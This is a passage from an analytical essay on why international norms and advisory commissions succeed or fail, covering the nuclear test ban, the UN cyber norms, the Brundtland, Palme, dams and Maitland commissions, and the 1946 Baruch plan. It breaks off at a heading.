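The treaty also avoids one of the disputes of 1959, because the organisation in Vienna supplies the data but leaves each state to judge whether an event was a violation.

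### The treaty in Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not.

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that the treaty would make the American arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat undetected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that no president has asked the Senate to vote again. China signed in 1996 but has not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States.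 The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that officials in Moscow blame Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect.

All three governments have nevertheless refrained from open testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in July 1996. North Korea is the only country known to have tested in this century. The monitoring network, which has operated provisionally for years, detected all six North Korean explosions.

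Moscow and Washington stopped testing before negotiations on the treaty began, so the treaty cannot explain why they stopped. They had already carried out more than 1,700 tests between them and could maintain their weapons without more. The monitoring network probably helps to sustain their restraint, because any government that resumed testing at a militarily useful size would almost certainly be detected. China gave up more by stopping, since it had run fewer than 50 tests, the last only weeks before the treaty was ready.

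Very small explosions are still difficult to detect. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a low-yield test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026). If the treaty were in force, its members could demand a short-notice inspection. China and Russia deny testing secretly, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026). President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, but it had not by late September 2026.

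Decoupling is also under discussion again. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in the autumn of 2026 to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the United States was seeking an arrangement with China for each to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could partly make up for the missing inspections.

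### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Since 2004, the UN has also convened six groups of government-appointed experts to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The first failed to agree on a report, but in 2013 the third agreed that international law applies to what states do online.

The fourth group had members from twenty states, including the United States, China and Russia. In 2015 it recommended eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and should not attack another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with computer break-ins. They should also consider "all relevant information" about an incident, including how hard it is to know who was responsible, according to the text reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021).

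Under the most important norm, a state should not conduct cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or impairs its service to the public. This qualification leaves a large gap because governments disagree about what international law forbids in cyberspace. The norms also do not ban spying.

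In December 2015 the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all UN members to be guided by the report. This was hardly a change of policy for the United States. Grigsby notes in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the US government had itself been promoting several of the norms. Washington had used the expert group to get rival governments to accept American proposals, so its support for the report is poor evidence that the group influenced American policy.

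The next group, with 25 members, ended in June 2017 without producing a report. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that states may defend themselves against a cyberattack, take countermeasures and apply the laws of war. Cuba's expert publicly objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise retaliation, and Russia and China were also reluctant. The American expert, Michele Markoff, complained that some participants seemed to want no limits on what their governments could do. The group failed to agree because the experts had no authority to compromise on when a state may use force.

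In 2018 the General Assembly created a working group open to every member, which Russia had proposed, and another small expert group, which the United States had proposed. Both reached agreement in 2021. The open group reaffirmed the eleven norms on behalf of all UN members, and the expert group explained how governments could carry out each one.

A second open working group ended in July 2025 with agreement on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that it follows two decades of temporary forums. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026. It works in five-year cycles and takes all decisions by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026), so any of the 193 members can block a new norm. CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator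 roles* reported that members had already argued in the preparatory meetings about who should run the forum's two thematic groups.

### The US-China understanding on commercial theft

In September 2015, three months after the expert group completed its report, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. This rule came from direct talks between the two governments, after American officials had indicated that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. It was not among the eleven norms in the expert group's report, which the two leaders also welcomed. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule in November.

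The evidence on whether China kept its promise is mixed. The American security company CrowdStrike said hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into a client's network the day after the announcement. In June 2016 another company, FireEye, reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

This decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Xi was also tightening his control of the armed forces. Part of the decline may not have been real, because much of the hacking seems to have moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at avoiding detection. The understanding may have prolonged a decline that other pressures had started, but FireEye's figures cannot separate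 these causes.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was clearly breaking the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with working with Chinese intelligence to steal business secrets in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping a promise it had made to avoid sanctions.

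### Attacks on infrastructure after 2015

In December 2015, the same month that the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with this attack and with NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union and the United States blamed Russia, which has denied responsibility for such attacks.

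In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into the computers of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis, which China denied. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had made similar preparations by placing potentially disruptive code inside Russia's electricity grid, though President Trump called the story untrue. The norm on infrastructure does not clearly forbid any of this, because it covers damage and impairment but does not mention preparations for them.

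The major powers have largely observed a nuclear test ban that is not in force, but they or their hackers have repeatedly acted against the purpose of cyber norms that every UN member has endorsed. Meyer (2026) writes in *Global Cyber Security* that great-power rivalry has outpaced the effort to agree on norms.

One likely reason is that nuclear tests are easier to detect than cyberattacks. Hundreds of stations monitor for nuclear explosions, but no shared system records cyberattacks, and a government that blames another often has to rely on secret intelligence. Washington and Moscow also had little immediate need for more nuclear tests, whereas their intelligence services routinely break into foreign computers and would lose a great deal by stopping.

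The norms have given governments a common standard for public accusations. When the European Union blamed Russia for the satellite attack, it said that Russia had violated expectations set by all UN members, including Russia itself. The EU can also freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks, and it first used this power in 2020 against Russian, Chinese and North Korean targets. Such measures penalise attackers, but there is little sign that they have stopped Russian or Chinese operations.

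### A private commission and the "public core"

Two think tanks launched the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace in 2017 with support from the Dutch government. Its members included former officials, engineers and researchers, some of them from Russia and China. They spoke only for themselves, without instructions from any government.

In November 2017 the commission proposed that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "general availability or integrity of the public core" of the internet. It used "public core" to mean the systems the whole network depends on, such as those that direct traffic and translate web addresses into the numbers computers use. The Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders had already developed the idea in a 2015 report for a body that advises the Dutch government.

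The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to help governments develop policies that sustain the "general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". This wording is too close to the commission's to be a coincidence. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, also sat on the commission and could easily have introduced the phrase into the law.

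The EU adopted the commission's phrase but not its rule. The commission had asked states not to attack the public core, whereas the Act gives an EU agency the job of helping to protect it. European lawmakers could accept the phrase easily because the Act does not restrict what any government's hackers may do abroad.

The commission could publish its proposal within a year of its founding because it did not need the consent of the American, Russian or Chinese governments. For the same reason, the proposal did not bind those governments, even politically. In their 2021 reports, both UN groups listed the technical infrastructure essential to the "general availability or integrity" of the internet as needing protection. Representatives agreed to those reports on behalf of all three governments.

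## Commissions of eminent persons: development, disarmament, dams and telephones

The cyberspace commission followed a pattern that dates mostly from the 1980s. A sponsor, usually a government, a UN agency or a foundation, chooses a subject and a chair and finds the money. A small staff commissions research, while the commissioners travel to hear from officials, experts and campaigners. They agree on one report, promote it for some months and disband.

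Brundtland's commission held public hearings for nearly three years and collected more than 10,000 pages of submissions, according to Evans. His own commission on intervention finished its report in just over a year, after five full meetings and eleven regional round tables. Temporary commissions have no time to build a reputation, so sponsors appoint people who already have one, and the same names recur. Brundtland, for example, sat on Olof Palme's disarmament commission before she led her own. After a commission disbands, nobody is responsible for checking what governments did with its report unless the sponsor or a former member takes on the job.

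### Brundtland and sustainable development

In December 1983 the UN General Assembly called for a special commission on the environment and development. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, agreed to lead it. The other members included William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency during part of the commission's work, the Chinese ecologist Ma Shijun and the Soviet biologist Vladimir Sokolov.

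The commissioners published *Our Common Future* in April 1987. Many poor countries suspected that environmental rules would keep them poor, while many environmentalists in rich countries thought economic growth was the problem. The commissioners offered both sides a common aim, sustainable development, which they defined as meeting the needs of the present without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. They argued that poor countries needed faster but less wasteful growth. Conservation organisations had used the term "sustainable development" in 1980, but few people outside their circles had noticed.

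The commissioners also asked for an international conference to follow up their report, and the General Assembly agreed to hold one. At that conference, the Rio Earth Summit of June 1992, 172 governments adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan of action, and opened treaties on climate and biodiversity for signature.

Evans fairly credits the commission with directly bringing about the summit, since governments did what the commissioners had asked. He goes too far when he traces the climate and biodiversity agreements to the report through Rio. Governments negotiated both treaties in separate talks, and the climate talks followed the first assessment by the IPCC. He also says the commission helped establish the ozone protocol, but governments had begun negotiating it in December 1986, four months before the report appeared.

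China was one of the first countries to write a national version of Agenda 21, which the State Council approved in March 1994. The plan helped to attract money, since officials presented a list of priority projects to foreign donors that July. In 1996 the national legislature made sustainable development an official strategy. The government had already declared environmental protection a basic national policy in 1983, before Brundtland's commission met. China's carbon dioxide emissions more than tripled in the twenty years after the plan was approved. They might have grown faster without it, but it did not stop the government from basing growth on coal.

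The Amsterdam Treaty, which member states signed in 1997, amended the European Union's founding law to make sustainable development one of the Union's aims. It also gave more prominence to the duty, dating from 1986, to consider the environment in every policy. This had some practical effect. When Helsinki invited bids to run its buses in 1997, it gave extra points for quiet vehicles with low emissions, and a losing company complained. In 2002 the European Court of Justice cited the treaty's clause on considering the environment when it ruled that cities could take such benefits into account as well as price, though they did not have to.

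In the United States the idea led mainly to more advice. President George H. W. Bush signed the climate treaty at Rio after American negotiators had kept binding targets out of it, but he refused to sign the biodiversity treaty. Bill Clinton signed the biodiversity treaty in June 1993, but the Senate has never approved it. That same month Clinton created the President's Council on Sustainable Development, where business executives, environmentalists and cabinet members discussed national goals but had no power to make rules. The council published its main report in 1996, when the Republican majority in Congress was hostile to new environmental regulation, and closed in 1999 without having produced a major law.

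All three governments adopted the phrase, and each decided for itself what it required. The phrase's vagueness helps explain why it spread so quickly. Apart from the wording, the clearest results were the summit and the plans, councils and treaty clause that followed it. These helped officials who already wanted stronger environmental policies, but they put little pressure on governments that did not want them.

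### Palme and common security

Olof Palme convened his commission in 1980, when he was leader of the opposition in Sweden and relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst in years. Its members included Cyrus Vance, who had just resigned as American secretary of state, and the West German politician Egon Bahr. The Soviet member was Georgy Arbatov, who directed Moscow's main institute for the study of the United States and sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee.

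Their 1982 report argued for "common security", the idea that neither of two opposing nuclear powers can become safer by making the other feel less safe. The threatened side will build more weapons or, in a crisis, may be tempted to strike first. The commissioners therefore proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip about 150 kilometres wide on each side of the border between the blocs, reducing conventional forces to equal and lower levels, and banning all nuclear tests.

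Neither superpower took up the plan. The Reagan administration was expanding the American armed forces, and Vance, a Democrat, had little influence on it. The Soviet leadership ignored the plan for three years. West Germany's Social Democrats liked the idea of common security but lost power in October 1982.

Soviet policy changed after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. In 1986 he told a party congress that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Reagan that eliminated a whole class of missiles, even though it required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many as the United States. In December 1988 he announced at the UN that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

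In *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994), the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen asked why the same ideas had changed policy in Moscow but not in Washington. Western peace researchers, arms control experts and Social Democrats had discussed common security with Soviet specialists such as Arbatov for years, in the Palme commission and elsewhere. Power in the Soviet Union was so centralised that these specialists could achieve almost nothing until the leader listened to them. Gorbachev was looking for new ideas, and once they had convinced him, he could impose the new policy. In the United States, advocates could easily reach members of Congress and the press, but they had to build a large coalition to change policy. They won some support for arms control but did not change the Reagan administration's basic view of security.

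Other scholars give the ideas less credit. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline was forcing the Soviet Union to retreat. Its economy had almost stopped growing, it was falling behind in technology, and it spent a far larger share of its income on defence than the United States did. Any leader would have needed to save money, and common security offered a respectable reason to do it. This argument explains why Gorbachev wanted to cut forces better than it explains why he chose such generous terms. His two predecessors inherited much the same economy and continued the confrontation. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that the pressure was growing every year, and that a fall in oil prices made it much worse in 1986.

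Even if these ideas influenced Gorbachev, they may not have reached him through the commission. He heard similar arguments from Soviet physicists and from Western politicians, including Bahr and the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt. Arbatov is an important witness to the commission's influence, but he had reason to emphasise his own part in a successful change of policy. Evans says that the commission "unquestionably" had a major influence on Gorbachev, especially on his idea of a "common European home". But the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already called Europe a common home on a visit to Bonn in November 1981, before the commission reported. The commission was probably one of several sources from which Gorbachev learned of common security, and historians have no good way to separate its influence from that of the others.

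### How opponents and builders of dams agreed

The World Commission on Dams had a much more specific subject and many more governments to persuade. By the mid-1990s campaigners had made large dams a serious embarrassment for the World Bank, which lent developing countries money to build them. In 1993 the Bank withdrew from the Sardar Sarovar dam in western India after an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment. The Indian government carried on with its own money. According to *Overreach and Response* (Briscoe, 2010), the Bank's lending for hydropower fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. John Briscoe is a well-informed source but not a neutral one, because he was the Bank's senior water adviser, helped to create the commission and then led the opposition to its guidelines.

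In April 1997 the World Bank and the conservation organisation IUCN invited about thirty supporters and opponents of dams to a workshop in Gland, Switzerland. Schulz and Adams (2022) describe the workshop in *Addressing conflict over dams*, drawing on interviews with people who attended. The organisers let participants spend the first morning venting their anger. Later, each participant drew a name from a hat and had to talk to that person, then introduce them to the group. The two sides agreed to set up an independent commission, which campaigners had been demanding since 1994. One activist had expected a fight over the commission and was surprised at how easily the others accepted it.

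Choosing the members was harder, and the organisers went through about sixty names before they settled on twelve in January 1998. The chair was Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister. Campaigners trusted him as a veteran of the struggle against apartheid, and dam builders accepted him because he had supported a large dam project in Lesotho. The members included Medha Patkar, who had led protests against Sardar Sarovar, and Göran Lindahl, the chief executive of ABB, an engineering company that made turbines for dams.

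The commissioners had thirty months, during which they consulted 1,400 participants and received 950 submissions, according to *Protecting Rivers and Rights* (Yan, 2010), written for the campaign group International Rivers. They concluded that dams had contributed greatly to development but had also driven 40 to 80 million people from their homes. Haya and Parekh (2011) report in *Hydropower in the CDM* that planners had underestimated how many people would have to move for each of the eight dams the commission's staff and consultants studied in depth, by between 2,000 and 40,000 people.

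Working through this evidence together brought the two sides closer. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond the data*, which summarises a 2025 study of the commission, describes former enemies reading documents side by side to understand each other's position. The new evidence affected supporters of dams more, but opponents learned from it too. One activist who had fought a dam in South Africa's Western Cape was later glad to have it during a drought.

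All twelve commissioners signed the report, which Nelson Mandela helped launch in London on 16 November 2000. Patkar added a comment that the report did not go far enough in questioning the kind of development that large dams represent. The report set out five core values, including fairness and efficiency, seven broad priorities and 26 detailed guidelines. It recommended that planners first establish what water or electricity people need and compare every way of supplying it. If they chose a dam, they should negotiate with the people it would harm and obtain the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples.

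### China, India and the World Bank refuse

Few people objected to the values and priorities, but most governments that were building dams rejected the guidelines. The World Bank sent Briscoe and a colleague to ask some of its borrowers for their views, and he quotes their replies. China suggested renaming the report "Anti-dams and anti-development". India called the guidelines "not acceptable to us" and complained that the commissioners had ignored its data on successful projects. Brazil warned that financing for new dams would stop if the Bank made the guidelines compulsory.

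These governments thought rich countries were trying to deny them the kind of dams that rich countries had already built for themselves. By Briscoe's figures, dry rich countries such as Australia and the United States could store about 5,000 cubic metres of water per citizen, and India only 150. The governments also objected to giving local groups or campaigners a veto over national projects. Even Ronnie Kasrils, who succeeded Asmal as South African water minister, told him that an elected government would not surrender its power in this way.

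Asmal insisted that the guidelines were advice and not "laws to be obeyed rigidly". But campaigners demanded that the World Bank comply with all 26, and leaders of one campaign group said the recommendations would "virtually preclude" future dams, so governments had good reason to treat the guidelines as a threat.

In 2003 the Bank accepted the values and priorities but refused to comply with the guidelines. It gave three reasons. It considered prior informed consent a veto over decisions that belonged to the state. It wanted to keep working with countries that were not yet negotiating with their neighbours over shared rivers, whereas the commissioners wanted lenders to stay away from such countries. And it thought negotiating at every stage would make almost any dam impossible to build.

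Some campaigners believed that the Bank had encouraged the governments to refuse. Sources close to the commission gave similar accounts to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, and a Bank spokesperson denied them. Briscoe calls the idea that he could have pressured China, India and Brazil laughable. The governments had strong reasons of their own to refuse, so lobbying probably did not decide the matter.

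China and India had little stake in the report because neither had taken much part in writing it. The original members included Shen Guoyi, an official in China's water ministry, but China was then building the Three Gorges Dam, the largest hydropower project in the world. The Chinese government says it withdrew in 1998. Schulz and Adams say Shen formally resigned in January 2000 and had been little involved before then. The commission's secretary-general, Achim Steiner, replaced her.

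Schulz and Adams conclude in a later article, *The politics of environmental consensus* (2023), that the commissioners sacrificed outside support to reach agreement among themselves. According to Briscoe, the commissioners broke a promise to show a draft to the wider group of interested parties. Consulting that group would probably have led to weaker guidelines or no report at all. The climate panel's line-by-line approval has the opposite effect, since governments can remove what they dislike but find it harder to disown the result.

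### Lenders and carbon credits

A developing country that ignores the commission may still need a loan from a bank that follows it. Lenders can therefore enforce the recommendations from outside, as trade courts and blacklists do for other standards. In 2005 the commercial bank HSBC decided to require the dam projects it financed to comply with the commission's recommendations. Yan also lists the Swiss export credit agency, which expected developers to follow the seven priorities, and a US government agency that backed American investment abroad and included the priorities in its environmental checks. Two large public lenders in Europe promised only to take the recommendations into account.

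In a spending law of January 2014, Congress directed the US Treasury to oppose loans from international development banks for large hydroelectric dams, and took its definition of a large dam from the commission's report. The commissioners had wanted lenders to apply better standards to dams, not to refuse them all.

Lenders can enforce a standard only while borrowers cannot get money elsewhere. AlterNet's *How We Lost Our Best Opportunity to Ensure Safer Dams* (2010) notes that the World Bank's funding for dams rose from nothing in 1999 to a billion dollars in 2008, but that China soon overtook it as a source of money. China's export-import bank helped finance the Merowe dam in Sudan, where the authorities forced thousands of people out by flooding their villages. Countries with enough money of their own did not need foreign lenders. India, for example, completed the Sardar Sarovar dam in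 2017.

In 2016 the World Bank accepted part of what it had rejected, adopting rules that require borrowers to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples before moving them from land they traditionally own or use. The commission had helped publicise this principle, but the UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples is a more likely direct source, since 144 states had voted for it.

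The European Union provides the clearest example of the commission's guidelines being adopted in law. The Kyoto Protocol allowed industrial countries to meet part of their targets by paying for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. A dam that replaced a coal-fired power station could earn credits, which European companies could buy to emit more at home. The European Union's *Directive 2004/101/EC* (2004) required member states that approved hydroelectric projects above 20 megawatts to ensure that developers respected "relevant international criteria and guidelines", including the commission's.

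This gave the commission some influence in the countries that had rejected it. China and India had 78 per cent of the hydropower projects registered under the scheme in 2011, and developers of large dams there had to report how they had followed the commission's criteria if they wanted to sell credits in Europe.

European governments had disagreed about the rule from the start. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium pushed for it, while eight others, including France, Spain and Italy, opposed it. At first each country applied it in its own way. Britain's environment department wrote a checklist, described in International Rivers' *UK Government Checklist on WCD Compliance*, and asked developers for a declaration. Some carbon exchanges refused credits from large dams because they feared that one country might reject credits another had approved. In late 2008 the member states agreed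 on common guidelines and a standard report form.

Haya and Parekh asked the national authorities how the rule was working and found no project that any of them had rejected for failing to meet the commission's criteria. The developer hired and paid the auditor, although the commissioners had called for financially independent auditors. Developers told the researchers that approval was quite simple to obtain. They stated on the form whether they had planned compensation in consultation with the people affected and whether those people were satisfied with it, but the form did not require those people's agreement or proof of indigenous peoples' consent.

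The rule might still have discouraged some developers of bad projects from applying, which a search for rejections would not reveal. But it could not have had much effect on dam building as a whole. By 2011 companies had used about 277 million of these foreign credits in the EU's emissions trading system, and only about 5.5 million (2 per cent) came from large dams. The credits also added little to a large dam's income, so most developers could have gone ahead without them. The rule lost its practical purpose after 2020, when the EU stopped accepting foreign credits in the system.

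The dam industry wrote its own standard after 2000, partly because it had learned from the commission how well organised campaigners were. Water Power Magazine's *Revisiting the debate on large dams* describes the standard as a measurable version of what the commissioners had asked for, but reports that developers had made only limited use of it by 2020. By then governments and companies were again planning and building thousands of large dams.

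### Maitland and the telephone

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's telephone and radio networks, decided in 1982 to set up a commission on telephones in poor countries. Sir Donald Maitland, a retired British diplomat, led it. The commission concentrated on equipment, training and money, unlike the MacBride commission, which had reported in 1980 on the politics of world news.

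The commission published its report, *The Missing Link*, in January 1985. Three quarters of the world's 600 million telephones were then in nine countries, and Tokyo had more than the whole of Africa. Governments and lenders tended to treat telephones as a luxury, but *The Missing Link* argued that farmers needed them to find out prices and that doctors and businesses could not work well without them. It called for almost everyone in the world to be within easy reach of a telephone by the early twenty-first century.

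They estimated that this would require investing about 12 billion dollars a year in developing countries. They also asked for a new centre to advise those countries, funded by voluntary contributions from governments and companies, and suggested setting aside a small share of the revenue from calls between rich and poor countries.

The union opened the centre in 1985, but donors gave much less than it needed, and the union absorbed it into a new development bureau in the early 1990s. Rich countries never set up a general system for sharing call revenue, but poor countries received large sums through an older arrangement, in which a telephone company paid its foreign counterpart to connect each call. Americans made far more international calls than they received, so in 1996 American companies paid foreign companies over 5 billion dollars more than they got back. The Maitland commissioners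 had hoped to increase the flow of money to poor countries. The US Federal Communications Commission reduced it in 1997 because it thought American callers were paying too much, limiting the payments to between 15 and 23 cents a minute, depending on the other country's wealth.

China built its network largely without the kind of help the commissioners had proposed. It had about 3 million telephone lines in 1985 and about 145 million in 2000. The government had allowed telephone offices to charge new customers high connection fees since around 1980, and the offices used the money to expand. This policy began several years before the Maitland report, so the report could hardly have prompted it.

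In most poor countries, people got telephones mainly through mobile networks. A company could serve a whole district from one tower instead of running a wire to every house. Customers paid in advance, so the company did not have to send bills or risk bad debts. In the 1990s many governments also let private companies compete with the state telephone monopoly. In Uganda a private company that began service in 1998 soon had more customers than the old state operator. Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010.

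In 1987 the European Community reserved radio frequencies for a single digital mobile standard, GSM, so that people could use their phones across the continent and manufacturers could sell to one large market. Mass production lowered the price of handsets and equipment everywhere. European governments meant to serve their own customers and industries, but they probably did more to achieve Maitland's goal than all the donors to his centre.

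The Maitland commission may have helped persuade lenders and ministries that telephones deserved investment. It is harder to argue that access would have spread much more slowly without it, because mobile companies expanded wherever governments let them and customers could pay. Evans leaves the commission out of his table, although it seems to meet his criteria. His success rate therefore excludes at least one commission whose main requests for money failed.

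### Which of Evans's factors fit

Evans's advice to choose a narrow task and a known audience does not explain these results. Maitland had a narrow task and wrote for telephone ministries, lenders and equipment makers, but they provided little of the money he wanted. Brundtland's subject was almost as broad as that of the unsuccessful Commission on Global Governance, yet she had the most visible success of the four.

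The World Commission on Dams went furthest in following his advice to include sceptics. Its members agreed on guidelines, but most of the governments that would have had to follow them had stayed outside the commission. A diverse membership probably helps only if it includes people those governments trust.

Timing is a better explanation. Evans points out that Brundtland's commission was working during the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters and finished as the Cold War was easing, while Palme's reported at one of the Cold War's worst moments. But good timing is much easier to recognise afterwards. If Brundtland's report had failed, historians could have blamed the debt crisis in developing countries or the stock market crash of October 1987.

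Follow-up seems to have mattered most when a former member had access to decision-makers. Brundtland was prime minister again when her report came out, and Arbatov could reach Gorbachev. Steiner later ran the UN Environment Programme for ten years and kept promoting the dams guidelines, but he had no comparable influence in Beijing or Delhi.

Evans focuses less on what a government would have to give up. Governments gave up almost nothing by adopting the phrase "sustainable development". The dams guidelines would have required them to give up control over their own projects, and Maitland's plan would have cost rich countries money. Gorbachev is the exception because he gave up troops and missiles, but the Soviet Union could no longer afford them.

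## When a major power refuses: atomic energy and world communication

In 1946 an advisory body debated plans that would have meant far greater concessions by two governments than the dams guidelines. Under these plans, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs and the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreign officials.

The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Assembly asked the commission to propose ways to exchange basic science, keep atomic energy peaceful, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied "by way of inspection and other means". The commission could decide by majority vote, but it could only make recommendations. Its reports went to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent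 members could veto action.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee to work out what the United States should propose. A board under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, gave the committee technical advice. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious solution of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check.

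A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors of national programmes would have had to judge each government's intentions. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. If an inspector found a government secretly running such a plant, that would be a violation whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own and some time to respond.

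Governments could still run research laboratories and power stations under licence, using material that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing is not technically possible, although the consultants believed it was. The United States would have handed over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs.

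### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

Baruch's most controversial additions concerned punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He warned that a government could seize one of the authority's plants and might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

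Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by threatening war, and they could do that whether or not it had vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days later. Under his draft treaty, which the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* summarised, governments would destroy their atomic weapons within three months and pass laws against violations within six, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs.

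The two governments moved somewhat closer in the autumn. In July Gromyko had said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, the N.Z. Press Association reported. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any verification. A month later Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, without a veto. But he still wanted the bomb to be banned first and punishment to be subject to the veto.

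### Ten votes to none

The commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, including Britain, France and Nationalist China, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a New York Herald Tribune dispatch, described the result as a triumph for the American plan.

The majority in favor of the plan was misleading, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that Gromyko, the Soviet representative, had declined to take part in discussing the draft. Unlike the later UN groups on cyberspace, which worked by consensus, the atomic commission could issue a report over the objections of a member whose consent the plan needed.

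The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which its members admitted a stalemate. The next month the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing all three reports. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the talks ended in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

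### The Atomic Energy Act

American law meanwhile moved in the opposite direction from American diplomacy. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It created a civilian agency to run the American programme and made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb. It also prohibited sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Act cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs and decided in January 1947 to make its own.

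The act left room for an agreement, since one clause provided that any later treaty on atomic energy would override it. But the fight over the bill damaged the cause of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how scientists who might have campaigned for an agreement spent much of 1946 lobbying to keep the domestic programme out of military control. Republicans who had sided with the armed forces on the bill tended to side with them against international control too.

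The United States also kept building weapons. It tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, while the commission was meeting, and its stockpile grew from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to about 50 a year later. Neither superpower changed its weapons programme because of the commission's recommendations.

### Three explanations for the failure

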